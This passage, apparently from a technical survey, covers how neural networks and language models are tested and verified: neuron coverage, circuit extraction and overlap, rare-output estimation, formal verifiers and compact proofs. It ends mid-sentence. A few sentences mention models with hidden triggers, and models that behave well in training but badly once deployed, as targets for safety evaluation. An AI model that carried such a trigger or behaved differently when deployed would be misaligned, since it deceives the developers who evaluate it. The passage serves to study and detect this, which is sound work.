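DeepXplore uses neuron coverage to generate tests. It takes several networks trained for the same job and gradually changes an ordinary input so that inactive neurons activate and the networks disagree. A disagreement means at least one network is wrong, so nobody has to label the new input. The method found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One steering network correctly turned left on a photograph of a road, but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

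High neuron coverage is easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all neurons, and reports finding unusual behaviour even after coverage reached 100%. Coverage also depends on the threshold above which a neuron counts as activated. In a six-neuron example from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the same input covers 67% of the neurons at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75.

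The five directions of the pentagon show what the measure leaves out. Suppose five ReLU neurons each read one direction, with no bias. An input along direction 1 activates neurons 1, 2 and 5, and the opposite input activates neurons 3 and 4, so these two inputs achieve 100% neuron coverage. But what the layer computes depends on which neurons are active together. The neurons' five boundary lines divide the plane into ten regions, and the layer applies a different linear function in each. The two inputs have visited only two of the ten. (The other 22 of the 32 conceivable combinations can't occur, like infeasible paths.)

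Counting regions instead of neurons would fix this example, but a real layer has far too many regions for any test suite to cover. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reports that when a space is divided this finely, natural inputs are very sparse in it, while adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause an error) are everywhere. It concludes that coverage-guided testing probably found errors because it searched for adversarial inputs, not because of the coverage.

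Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether coverage predicts the quality of a test suite. They generated 2,095 suites for eight image networks, using two standard methods of making adversarial examples, and added a term that pushes more neurons to activate. Each of the 64 results for a criterion is a correlation between neuron coverage and that criterion:

| Criterion | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
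|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Natural-looking inputs | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Balanced range of outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

These are correlations, and "errors found" means successful adversarial attacks, which are only one kind of failure. Even so, they are strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn that raising it can make a test suite worse, though they don't go so far as to call the measure useless.

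Successors to neuron coverage divide up activations more finely or compare them with the training data. One splits each neuron's range into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another, NLC, measures how widely neurons' outputs spread and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that adding a test can lower NLC. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding inputs that give 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger suite contains every test in the smaller one. NLC's designers suggested ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

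Nearly all this work concerned image networks. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage criteria on transformer language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. Altered inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than altered inputs that didn't, so the criteria responded mainly to novelty. They were better at measuring variety. Coverage tracked how widely the inputs were spread in 26 of 33 configurations, and how evenly they were divided among categories in 30.

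### Active features

Features are a more natural unit of coverage than neurons if each feature stands for one thing. *RACC* (2026) measures the share of a model's safety-related features that at least one prompt in a test suite activates, which is neuron coverage with features in place of neurons. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to list the task-relevant features that a dataset fails to activate, and *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) uses such features to look for what benchmarks leave out. A list of missing features is more useful than a percentage because someone can write prompts to activate them.

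*Less is Enough* also proves that its measure of feature coverage is exact, but this follows from defining coverage in terms of the features its autoencoder finds. If the autoencoder has missed a feature, the measure can't show that the prompts don't test that feature.

Activating every feature once would still leave most combinations untested. The 30 million features of Claude 3.5 Haiku's largest transcoder form about $4.5 \times 10^{14}$ pairs, but only about 235 features are active on a token, which tests about 27,500 pairs. Testing every pair would take at least 16 billion tokens, even if no pair came up twice. Many pairs may be impossible, and nobody knows how many, so the total number of possible pairs is as uncertain as the denominator was for the jump table.

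### One task, several circuits

Coverage would matter less if a model used one mechanism for each task, because a single good graph would then explain every prompt of that kind. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for indirect object identification, a standard task in interpretability research, in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" and should continue with "Mary". The prompts used 15 wordings, with the correct name appearing either first or second.

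Their method finds a circuit from one run, without a transcoder. It starts from the components that directly affect the answer. When an attention head attends to a particular position, the method splits the outputs of earlier components along the directions that the head's QK part responds to. It then removes the most influential pieces until the head's attention falls below a threshold. The removed pieces become edges of the circuit, and the method repeats the process further back. In GPT2-small, an average circuit for this task has 85 nodes and 154 edges.

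To compare two circuits $A$ and $B$, Franco and colleagues use the Jaccard overlap,

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Two circuits of 150 edges each that share 100 edges have an overlap of 0.5, because they share 100 of their 200 distinct edges. The researchers grouped the prompts whose circuits overlapped most.

In GPT2-small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups according to the order of the names, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, another small model, they formed many smaller groups according to the wording. Both models solved every prompt in the comparison, so their answers did not reveal these differences.

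Listing the components involved wouldn't always reveal the difference either. In GPT2-small, the same attention head moves the right name to the output in both groups, but it receives very different inputs. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. When it comes first, the head uses more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. In their statistical test, 63% of the signals in GPT2-small had a description that worked better than chance, compared with 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. The method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to produce its output.

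The team repeated the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese with mGPT, a multilingual model. Circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. They also differed more between languages that were further apart in syntax (correlation 0.83) or ancestry (0.88). These correlations are weak evidence because four languages make only six pairs, although Gemma-2 2B gave similar ones.

So the fourth premise is too strong. A circuit for one prompt in GPT2-small is a fair guide to other prompts with the same name order, whatever their wording. But an analyst has to study other prompts to learn that name order matters and wording doesn't, and this pattern doesn't hold for Pythia.

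Even the role of a single feature can be unclear from one prompt. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) studies a graph of Gemma-2 2B completing "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". One feature was most active on "is", so it might have been a detector for that word. On other prompts, it peaked on "is", "the" or "as", usually just before "capital", so it evidently promotes saying "capital".

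Birardi and Paulo used four or five such extra prompts to sort each graph's features into groups. To test the groups, they suppressed those for another state and amplified those for Texas. The model then answered "Austin" for 40 of the 49 other states, compared with 38 when a human annotator had chosen the Texas groups and none when the features were random. On new tasks, the automatic groups redirected 78% of answers about book authors but only 19% of those about painters. A few extra prompts can establish what some features do, but the results vary greatly in quality between subjects.

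### When the method makes the difference

Two circuits can also differ because the search for them is unreliable. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, looked for the small set of connections between heads and MLPs that produces the answer to one question. They replace the values on all other connections with values from a corrupted question, which lacks the key information. If the model scores $m$ on the question and $m'$ on the corrupted one, and the circuit scores $c$, then the circuit's faithfulness is

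$$1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{m - c}{m - m'}\right|, 1\right).$$

For example, if the model scores 0.8 on the question and 0.3 on the corrupted one, a circuit that scores 0.6 gets $1 - 0.2/0.5 = 0.6$. A circuit that scores 1.0 gets the same result, because its score also differs from the model's by 0.2.

Wu and Barez first applied a standard method, which scores each connection by its estimated effect on the answer. On indirect object identification, a circuit of 1,000 of GPT2-small's 32,491 connections, chosen by averaging scores over the whole dataset, recovered about 65% of the model's performance. Circuits of the same size chosen separately for each prompt recovered less than half, because scores from a single prompt are noisy and ignore how connections work in combination.

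In one case, the method failed to find a good circuit from a prompt, but from paraphrases of that prompt it found small, faithful circuits that also worked on the original. The model could evidently answer with few connections that the search had missed. Wu and Barez therefore developed a method that samples several candidate circuits and keeps the best. On multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, circuits with 1.3% of the connections recovered about 60% of performance on average. On MMLU's astronomy questions, the standard method had needed about 26% of the connections just to beat a random selection.

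The way researchers compare circuits can matter even more. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. They generated the proofs from fixed rules, so they knew which steps each task required. They then compared a dense model's circuits with those of a model that had 75% of its weights set to zero.

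Much of the apparent similarity between the models' mechanisms came from how the procedure broke ties. The ten highest-scoring attention heads in each model had a Jaccard overlap of 0.666, but many heads had equal scores, and the procedure took tied heads in numerical order, so it tended to pick the same ones in both models. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.028. Groups of connections overlapped by 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected from a random selection that took their scores into account.

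A high overlap also needs to be compared with a baseline. When Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit twice from the same model, the groups of connections overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but in the sparse model, random circuits of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77. Some conclusions were more robust. For example, the same training conditions led to larger circuits across different extraction methods.

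This doesn't invalidate the result for GPT2-small, since random search errors wouldn't sort prompts neatly by the order of two names. But low overlap between two individual graphs is poor evidence that the model works differently on the two prompts, and high overlap is equally poor evidence that it works the same way unless someone has checked how much overlap to expect by chance.

### Published circuits on their worst inputs

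Researchers usually judge a circuit by its average performance over a set of prompts, which can hide failures on a few of them. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the worst failures of three published circuits. Their tasks are indirect object identification, completing phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year, and predicting the next parameter in a Python function's documentation.

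For each task, the experiment paired every one of 1,000 ordinary inputs with every one of 1,000 corrupted inputs, giving a million pairs. For each pair, the model ran on the ordinary input, but with everything outside the circuit replaced by values from the corrupted input. The experiment then measured the KL divergence between the outputs of the full model and the circuit, which is zero if the two agree exactly.

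| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Even the averages are high. Assuming natural logarithms, the divergence would be 5.15 if the model were certain of a word to which the circuit gave a probability of 0.6%. The averages are high partly because this test was harsher than the original ones. Its corrupted inputs could differ in the object and the place, while the original tests changed only the names.

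The worst cases for indirect objects often involved a romantic object (a kiss or a necklace). Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts but are dormant in most others. The dataset had only eight objects, so the circuit may fail on others too. In seven of the ten worst cases for Python documentation, the corrupted input was the same function, and the circuit tended to predict that function's `file` parameter.

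The circuit for later years did better. Its most likely answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases. Those cases were the worst because they pair a late year such as 94, which leaves few valid answers, with a corrupted input ending in 01, which makes nearly every answer valid.

Random sampling can bound how often a circuit does badly, but not its worst case. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that with 1,049 independent samples, one of the highest values in the sample is at least the true 99th percentile with 95% probability. The same guarantee for the 99.9th percentile, with a tighter margin and 99.9% probability, requires 31,236 samples. However large the sample, the bound leaves out some fraction of inputs, on which the circuit could do arbitrarily badly.

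### When nothing turns up

The same limit applies to any behaviour that testers look for and don't find. If a behaviour occurs on a fraction $p$ of prompts, the probability that $n$ independent prompts all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest $p$ that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

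Suppose testers try 10,000 prompts and never see a model give dangerous medical advice. The true rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model answering a million similar prompts a day would give such advice about 300 times a day. Ruling out a rate above one in a billion would take three billion prompts.

Attribution graphs allow far fewer samples. Birardi and Paulo cite an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to read one, so reading 300 would take 600 hours. Even if all 300 were perfectly accurate and none showed a given mechanism, that mechanism could still operate on 1% of prompts.

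The calculation also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the model will receive in use. If someone is searching for a prompt that makes the model misbehave, the frequency of such prompts in ordinary text is a poor guide to how soon they will find one. A model may also have a hidden trigger, an input pattern that changes its behaviour and that ordinary prompts almost never contain.

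### Estimating rare outputs from a model's internals

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often a model's top prediction would be a particular token on random input. They focused on probabilities too small to estimate by ordinary sampling. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and drew each input token independently, following one of eight patterns, such as random English words or tokens from Python code.

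To measure the true probabilities, they first ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per pattern. They then chose 256 output tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

One approach, called importance sampling, makes the rare output more common and then corrects for it. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of an input and $q(x)$ its probability under a new distribution, then

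$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, \mathbf{1}[M(x) = t]\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the model $M$ predicts token $t$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose one input in a million leads to the token, and the new distribution makes those inputs 10,000 times as likely. Then 1% of the samples lead to the token, each counts for 1/10,000, and the estimate is the correct one in a million.

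Wu and Hilton chose the new distribution using gradients, which show how changing an input token would affect the target's score. One version treats each position separately, while the other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that work together. Both depend on finding inputs that produce the rare output.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find any inputs that produce the target token. Its main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the model's last internal vector on $n$ random inputs. It splits each vector into two parts, $a$ along one chosen direction and $b$ for the rest, and then combines every $a$ with every $b$. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial vectors. The estimate is the share of these for which the target token would score highest.

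The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but the calculation ensures only that they are uncorrelated, which is weaker. If the inputs that produce an extreme $a$ also tend to produce the right $b$, the estimate will be too low. If no input produces both, the estimate can be positive even though the output is impossible. This is the same kind of false alarm that the interval analysis gave for the pentagon.

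To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton used a loss that depends only on the ratio of the true probability $p$ to the estimate $q$:

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1.$$

The penalty is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. Before scoring, the researchers adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve, partly because many estimates were exactly zero.

Both kinds of importance sampling did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which did better than a simple method that fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The bell curve was barely better than always guessing the best-fitting constant. Among the importance samplers, treating positions separately worked better in the smaller models, and the random walk worked better in the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in the larger models.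 Results varied considerably between input patterns.

Wu and Hilton still want better versions of the second approach, because searching for examples can fail completely. In their example, a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but estimating that hash's probability is easy, since every hash is about equally likely. An estimate that doesn't depend on examples could also help in training. Training a model to reduce an importance-sampling estimate amounts to training on the bad inputs the sampling finds, which developers already do. Reducing an estimate based on activations might make a behaviour rarer even if nobody has found an input that causes it.

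They also suggest applying the method to models that behave well in training but badly once deployed. Developers could define a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every possible deployment prompt at least a tiny probability, and then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic. Their experiments were far simpler than this. They used independent input tokens and looked at a single output token, whereas the behaviours that worry developers usually involve long outputs or a series of actions.

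## Guarantees that hold for every input

Sampling can show that a behaviour is rare, but only a sound analysis can show that it never happens. Interval analysis, one such analysis for programs, also works for neural networks because a network is a sequence of simple operations on numbers.

### Passing ranges through a network

A neural network verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a description of the outputs that count as failures. It tries to prove that no allowed input leads to a failure, or else to find one that does. Suppose a network has a single input $x$, between −1 and 1, and the output

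$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5).$$

The output is 0 for negative $x$, rises to 0.5 and then stays there. In this example, any output above 0.6 counts as a failure. Interval analysis puts the first neuron in $[0, 1]$ and the second in $[0, 0.5]$, so it has to allow outputs up to 1. An output of 1 would require the first neuron to be at its maximum while the second is at zero. That is impossible because both depend on the same $x$, but the intervals don't capture that dependence.

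Many current verifiers preserve the connection by bounding each neuron with a straight line. On this range, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is at most $(x+1)/2$ and $\text{ReLU}(x-0.5)$ is at least $(x-0.5)/2$. Subtracting the second bound from the first cancels $x$ and gives an upper bound of 0.75, which is better but still too high. The verifier then splits the problem at $x = 0$, where the first neuron switches on. For negative $x$, both neurons are off and the output is 0. For positive $x$, the first neuron equals $x$ and the second is at least $x - 0.5$, so the output is at most 0.5. Both halves pass, which proves the network safe on every number between −1 and 1.

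This method is called branch and bound. Given enough time it is exact for ReLU networks, but every split can double the number of cases. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the networks on which developers currently test their tools. These are some of them:

| Network | Parameters | Input values that can vary |
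|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image classifier for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. In some of the VGGNet16 problems, only one pixel can change. The vision transformers are much smaller, but their designers still had to simplify them, using two or three layers, three attention heads and a kind of normalisation that is easier to verify. Their problems ask whether changing every pixel by up to 1/255 of its range can change the classification. These transformers classify only about 60% of images correctly.

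Even for moderate networks, some questions remain open. While one set of tests was being prepared, α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about image classifiers and ran out of time on 2,994. The hardest network classified 85.4% of its test images correctly, but the verifier could certify only 60.3% of them against small changes.

Most of these guarantees are local, covering a small box around one example. A few tests cover a system's whole range of operation, but their networks have only two to six inputs. The sentence classifier's guarantee is also limited because the verifier checks only the small network that classifies sentence vectors, not the language model that produces them. The box it checks contains the vectors of paraphrases the designers generated, so the vector of a paraphrase they didn't generate could fall outside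 it.

Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition includes logical puzzles encoded as networks, with answers the organisers already know. It deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. One entrant, SobolBox, estimates the range of outputs from sampled points, and its developer calls the resulting proofs "high-confidence but unsound". Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round at every step, so the result in cases very close to the limit can depend on the software that runs the network.

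### Circuits with a certificate

A verifier can also check an explanation of a network. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use α,β-CROWN to find circuits that match the full model throughout a region instead of only on sampled inputs. They require that

$$|f_C(z) - f_G(z)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the region},$$

where $f_G$ is the full model's score for the correct class, and $f_C$ is the circuit's score with everything outside the circuit set to zero. Since the verifier takes one network at a time, they place a copy of the circuit beside the full model, feed both the same input and ask the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs.

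A second version deals with the choice of replacement values. Zeros and averages are both somewhat arbitrary, and a circuit may work with one and fail with the other. In this version, the copy runs on a fixed example, and the values for everything outside the circuit come from running the full model on any input in the region. A certificate then covers every set of replacement values that the model can produce in that region.

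The search started from the whole network and tried removing one component at a time, keeping each removal that the verifier could certify. The components were neurons in the digit network and filters (units that detect one pattern across an image) in the others. Each certified circuit had to work for three examples and for every input in a small box around each. A comparison search used the same procedure but checked only the examples.

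| Task | Components in the network | Circuit checked on examples | Share that hold throughout the region | Certified circuit | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The certified circuits hold in 100% of cases by construction. Over half of the ordinary circuits failed within a tiny distance of the examples used to find them (for the digits, a change of at most 0.01 in each input value), but adding fewer than four components on average was enough to prevent this. Circuits found using zeros as replacement values held in 38% to 58% of cases when other values from the region replaced the zeros.

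Enlarging the region makes the certified circuits larger, so they are still faithful but explain less. When digit inputs could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average certified circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons. For the photograph network, circuits certified against all replacement values contained an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters.

A certificate also concerns outputs rather than mechanisms. Hadad and colleagues describe a network whose output always equals its second input, $x_2$. One component computes $x_2$ directly. Two others compute $x_1$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$, where $\oplus$ is 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise, and combining them with $\oplus$ also gives $x_2$. Both circuits match the network on every input, and neither does if any part is removed. No certificate of this kind can show which circuit better explains how the network gets its answer.

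Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The team capped each query at 45 seconds of branch and bound, and acknowledges that current verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models.

### Proving that a model finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, wanted guarantees that cover every input to a task. They trained 151 transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head, no MLP and a residual stream of 32 dimensions. There are $64^4$ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, which is few enough to test them all. Training used less than 2.5% of these inputs, and the models' average accuracy is 99.92%.

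The team first worked out from the QK and OV tables that the model attends to the largest number and copies it. In the QK table, the attention score rises steadily with the number attended to, and each increase of one multiplies the attention by about 3.4. The score hardly depends on the last number, where the model gives its answer. In the OV table, attending to a number mostly raises that number's own logit. This fails for numbers below about 7, but it matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly one input in 7,000. The order of the numbers and the direct route around the attention head have little effect.

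When the numbers are far apart, nearly all the attention goes to the largest. For 63, 62, 62 and 62, however, the 63 gets only about 53%, because it gets 3.4 times as much attention as each 62 and there are three 62s. Whether the model answers correctly then depends on the details of the OV table.

Like a list of the largest virtual weights, this account is not a guarantee, because the small entries it leaves out could combine to produce errors. To turn it into a proof, the team has to assume that whatever the account leaves out takes the most harmful values possible, which they call pessimal ablation. An ordinary ablation sets part of a network to zero or to its average, which may happen to do no damage.

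Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any model of this design. The second is a record of that calculation for one particular model. The argument is short compared with the record, so the proof's length depends mainly on the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

The simplest calculation runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. A shorter one uses the fact that an attention head computes a weighted average. Let $s_i$ be the attention score of the number at position $i$, let $L_i$ be the amount by which attending to it favours the right answer over some wrong one, and let $d$ be the same amount for the direct route. The right answer's total lead is

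$$\frac{\sum_i e^{s_i} L_i}{\sum_i e^{s_i}} + d = \frac{\sum_i e^{s_i}(L_i + d)}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}.$$

The denominator is positive, so the sign depends only on the numerator, which is a sum with a separate term for each number. Replacing two different numbers with two copies of the more harmful one therefore cannot increase that sum. For example, if order has no effect and the inputs (12, 50, 12, 7) and (31, 50, 31, 7) both give 50, then (12, 50, 31, 7) also gives 50.

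The calculation then only has to cover combinations of three numbers (the largest, the last and one other), assuming their order has the worst possible effect. The team calls this the cubic proof because the work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input.

The sub-cubic proofs avoid going through all combinations of three. Since attention depends mainly on size, they can treat all numbers well below the largest as a group and assume the most harmful OV effect found in that group. They also assume the most harmful direct effect that any last number could have. If the second-largest number is too close to the largest, they count the input as an error.

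### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

The table below gives averages over the 151 models. An input is "cleared" if the proof shows that the model answers it correctly. The last two columns follow from the guaranteed accuracy and the 16.8 million possible inputs.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Inputs not cleared | Share of these that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 | 13,000 | 100% |
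| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 0.9531 | 787,000 | 1.7% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 | 5.0 million | 0.3% |
| Quadratic attention and direct route | $2^{21}$ | 0.283 | 12.0 million | 0.1% |

In terms of the sets defined for programs, $C$ contains the inputs that the model gets wrong, and $S$ contains those that a proof can't rule out as errors. Every proof in the table is sound because $C \subseteq S$, but only the exhaustive proof is also exact. The cubic proof already has about 60 times as many possible errors as real ones, so most of the errors it reports are false alarms.

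The exhaustive proof requires no understanding of the model, but it soon requires too much computation to be practical. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, it would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times as many as training GPT-3. The cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% for such models in less than two minutes. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts, so a proof that covers all of them must also avoid checking each one individually.

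Proofs take shortcuts by using an understanding of the model. Gross and colleagues measure that understanding by counting the numbers someone would still need to look up if the structure the proof assumes were exactly right. The exhaustive proof treats the model as an arbitrary table with 64 logits for each of $64^4$ inputs, which leaves $2^{30}$ numbers. The cubic proof leaves $2^{14}$ and the sub-cubic proof leaves $2^{13}$.

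Incomplete understanding of a model weakens the guarantee. Some of the 102 proof strategies assume that the QK table is nearly rank one, meaning that every row is close to a multiple of the same list. Among proofs of the same type, models that fit this assumption better tended to have higher guaranteed accuracy. The relationship was moderate, accounting for about 40% of the variation where it was clearest.

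These proofs do not fully account for the difference between real numbers and rounded ones, though the team expects existing methods to solve this. The larger limitation is that the task has one right answer for every input, which makes accuracy easy to define. Many of the behaviours that worry developers have no such definition.

### Testing an explanation by proof

Proofs can also test explanations of a model, since a false explanation should make it hard to prove much about the model. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) tests explanations this way for a task on which two earlier teams had explained networks' behavior differently. The network takes two of the 120 ways of rearranging five objects and outputs the result of doing one after the other.

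The checking program takes the network's weights and an explanation, and it must never overstate the network's accuracy, even if the explanation is false. It first builds an idealised network that fits the explanation exactly. For each pair of inputs, it then calculates the smallest lead the idealised network could give the right answer and the most the real network's logits could change that lead. For example, if the lead is at least 5 and the change is at most 3, the real network must be right. If the change could be as large as 6, the pair stays undecided.

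Wu and colleagues' explanation implies a symmetry that makes the idealised lead the same for every input, so a single run is enough to find it. Across 100 trained networks, their check took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but 0% for about half. The team inspected the failures and found that many of these networks departed from the explanation in specific ways. Among the 55 networks without such departures, the average guaranteed accuracy was 91.7%.

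The earlier explanation based on cosets, which are groups of rearrangements that a neuron responds to in the same way, gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. The original evidence for it came from experiments that changed parts of the network. Wu and colleagues repeated those experiments on a network to which the coset explanation can't apply and got similar results, so the experiments were weak evidence for the explanation. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence, but a guarantee of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, because the proof based on it may use looser bounds than necessary. The coset explanation did describe real properties of individual neurons.

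The models that find the largest number have no MLP, so studying them doesn't show how to shorten a proof that involves one. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies the MLPs of networks that add numbers as on a clock face. According to the paper, an earlier analysis described an MLP by listing its output for every input, which compresses nothing and isn't feasible for larger inputs. In Wu and colleagues' summary, the new account treats the neurons as performing numerical integration, which makes it possible to bound the network's error in linear time.

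### Errors that multiply

Guarantees weaken quickly because a proof has to allow for all errors having the same sign. Suppose an explanation leaves out 1,000 terms, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the sum of the terms is typically about 0.3 in size. If nothing is known about the signs, the proof has to allow for a sum as large as 10.

Knowing how the parts fit together can avoid some of this loss. Suppose that one quantity, $f$, is 10 when $y = 0$ and 0 when $y = 1$. Another, $g$, is 0 when $y = 0$ and 10 when $y = 1$, plus or minus up to 1 depending on another variable. Adding their separate minimums gives −1, which is too low because the minimums occur at different values of $y$. If the part of $g$ that depends on $y$ is first moved into $f$, that total is 10 for both values of $y$, and only the variation of up to 1 needs a worst-case allowance. This gives the correct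 minimum, 9. The same rearrangement doubled the guarantee of the sub-cubic proof from 0.349 to 0.702, with about the same amount of computation. It relied on knowing which variable accounted for most of the variation.

The remaining errors often have no known structure. Approximating the finished QK table by its largest component leaves only a small error, but calculating the whole table takes a lot of computation. Gross and colleagues therefore tried approximating each of the matrices that go into it. Assuming the worst about how their errors combined gave a bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. The direct route barely affects the model's answers, but with a crude bound on the leftover part of that route, one strategy guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0000034, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. A bound designed for differences between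 logits, which determine the answer, raised the guaranteed accuracy to 0.633.

More layers make the problem worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate compact proofs with a crosscoder, a single set of features trained to reconstruct a model's activations at many layers at once. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error after layer $l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\, \varepsilon_{l-1} + \eta_l,$$

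where $K_l$ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs and $\eta_l$ is the new error it adds. If every layer can double a difference and adds 0.01, the bound after ten layers is 10.23, although the ten new errors total only 0.1. The real errors may be far smaller, since a layer need not magnify them as much as it could.

The new error at an MLP layer comes partly from multiple features acting on the same neuron. The proof attributes each neuron's behaviour to its strongest feature and treats the input from all others as error. In ordinary crosscoders for small language models that write stories, the strongest feature supplied only about 30% of a neuron's total input on average. An extra penalty during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. The resulting bounds are useful for a single MLP layer but still vacuous for the full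 model.

Gross and colleagues doubt that a short explanation always exists for why small errors do not build up in a network. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens. Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation is one such estimate, and it is reliable only to the extent that its independence assumption holds.

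## Combined methods in binary analysis and their counterparts for networks

Worst-case proofs cover every input but so far work only for small networks, while attribution graphs work for large models but cover one prompt each. People who analyse programs face a similar choice between static and dynamic analysis, and often combine them. Ernst pointed out in 2003 that wherever researchers use one, they may also be able to use the other, often to complement the first.

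Several established combinations of static and dynamic analysis have counterparts for neural networks. In some counterparts, each step of the original method has an equivalent that does the same job. Others have the same aim but pursue it differently.

### Weighting connections by use

A compiler can draw a graph of the jumps and calls in a program, but the graph doesn't show which routes the program uses most. To find out, a developer profiles the program by running it on typical inputs and counting how often it takes each route. The compiler then uses the counts to arrange the code so that common routes run fastest. In the jump-table example, 64 of the 256 possible bytes lead to each of entries 0, 1 and 2, and none lead to entry 3. A compiler might move the code for entry 3 out of the way, but it wouldn't delete that code just because its count was zero. An unrepresentative profile therefore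 makes the program slower but doesn't change its results.

Ameisen and colleagues weight the connections between transcoder features in a similar way. Let $a_s$ and $a_t$ be the activations of a source and a target, and $w_{s \to t}$ the virtual weight between them. The expected residual attribution (ERA) is

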